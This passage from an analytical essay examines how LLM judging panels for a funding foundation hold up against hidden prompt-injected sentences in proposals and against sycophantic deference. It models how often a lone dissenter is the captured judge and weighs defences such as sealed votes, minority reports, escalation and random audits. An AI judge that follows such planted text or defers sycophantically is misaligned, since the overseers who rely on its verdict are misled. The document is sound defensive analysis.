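In Kasprova and colleagues' experiment, the user was always wrong, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored 100%. The ranking gave models reason to distrust colleagues who tended to agree with the user, which could only push them towards the right answer. Kasprova and colleagues included random rankings as a control, which rules out that the gain came from merely mentioning sycophancy. They would also have needed users who were sometimes right to find out whether the models became more discerning or just more contrary.

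The experiment also measured deference to a user, which is different from deference to other agents. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied deference between agents, using prompts to place debaters on an eight-step scale from troublemakers, who readily disagree, to peacemakers, who put harmony above accuracy. According to Kasprova and colleagues, it found premature consensus and less useful disagreement. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, in *CONSENSAGENT*, found that sycophancy could also make debates longer, because agents that echoed each other needed extra rounds to reach consensus. A majority of good judges may not be enough protection. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Wynn and colleagues in which debate lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

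Training could in principle teach a judge when to change its mind. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained models both to reject misleading arguments and to accept helpful corrections, and compared them with models trained to do only one. Training in resistance made models less likely to accept misinformation or to abandon an answer under pressure. Including helpful corrections matters because a model that never changes its mind would pass any test of resistance.

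### When the dissenter is the captured judge

More dissent could only help in these experiments, because Asch's actors were wrong on the trials that counted, Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter was always right, and Kasprova and colleagues' user was always wrong. The foundation has no guarantee that dissent will help, because a dissent rule protects whoever is in the minority, right or wrong.

If the hidden sentence has captured only A, and B and C favour rejecting the proposal, then A is the dissenter. An instruction not to conform makes A harder to persuade, and having to defend a sealed vote encourages it to keep arguing for funding. If the panel also has a critic who attacks the leading verdict, both A and the critic argue for the proposal against B and C.

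Now suppose the sentence has swayed A and B, and C dissents. The same rules help C hold out, but C still loses two to one unless it persuades one of them, and the instruction not to conform makes them harder to persuade. If that instruction worked perfectly on every judge, none would ever change its verdict, and the foundation would be paying for a discussion that gave the same result as a plain vote.

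In the three-judge model with independent captures, each judge follows the sentence with probability *h*. The ratio of panels with a lone captured judge to panels with a lone clean one is

$$\frac{3h(1-h)^2}{3h^2(1-h)} = \frac{1-h}{h}$$

At *h* = 0.2, the lone dissenter is the captured judge four times as often as the clean one, and at *h* = 0.02, 49 times as often. The dissenter is more often the clean judge only when the text captures most judges, as at *h* = 0.7. So a rule that gives the minority extra influence will give it to the attacker more often as the foundation's judges get better at resisting injected text.

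The foundation could reduce this problem by testing its judges on proposals planted with hidden instructions and giving less weight to judges that often follow them. As with Stan and Napoletano's weights, though, a trusted judge could still follow hidden instructions in a new text.

If the injected sentence sways all three judges, there is no dissenter to protect. An assigned critic might still object, but it would be more dependable if it hadn't read the sentence. Ma et al. found that debates improved when they added a critic that ignored the misleading cue. Some panels treat agreement as a reason to stop, which would make matters worse. You et al. describe controllers that use the level of agreement to decide whether judges should continue, stop or escalate the case. Such a controller would spend the least time on proposals whose injected text had swayed the most judges.

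### Minority reports and escalation

A minority report doesn't change the vote, so a captured judge can't use it to decide the verdict. If A is the only dissenter, the foundation rejects the proposal and its programme officer receives A's case for funding. The officer might find that case convincing, but unusually warm praise for a weak proposal could also be a reason to open the file. If C is the only dissenter, its report may be the only sign that the panel has funded something it shouldn't have.

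The foundation should base the minority report on the sealed votes. In the code-judging experiment described earlier, one round of debate eliminated all disagreement, so nobody would have been left to write one at the end. Sealed votes also show who changed sides. If B withdraws a vote to reject and can cite only A's enthusiasm, the officer can see that A persuaded B. Even a better explanation would be weaker evidence than it seems that B was right to switch, since models often seem to change their answers before they write any reasons.

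Escalation goes further by taking the decision away from a divided panel. Take the three-judge model again at *h* = 0.2, and suppose that a person who examines the file always decides correctly. If the foundation escalates whenever the sealed votes differ, the attacker wins only by capturing all three judges:

| How the text captures judges | A majority backs funding | The judges split and a person decides | All three back funding |
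|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| With correlation 0.391 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 8.3% |
| All or none | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Escalation cuts the attacker's success rate from 10.4% to 0.8% when judges are captured independently, but only from 14.2% to 8.3% when captures are moderately correlated. It has no effect when the judges are always captured together.

The table overstates the human reviewer's reliability, since someone reading the printed page may miss white text. It also leaves out the extra reviews that honest disagreement between judges would cause. The seven judges in the code experiment voted unanimously on only a quarter of the cases, so escalating every split would have sent the other three quarters to a person. A panel of three would split less often, and the foundation could escalate only wide differences in score. But an attacker who wanted to overload the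 reviewers could write proposals that divide the judges, much as entrants in the Kaggle contest did with essays.

Unanimous approvals also need some checking. In Xin and colleagues' tests, successful injections made four reviewers' scores almost identical, so a rule that flags only disagreement would let such papers through. The foundation could have a person read a random sample of unanimously approved proposals, including any hidden text.
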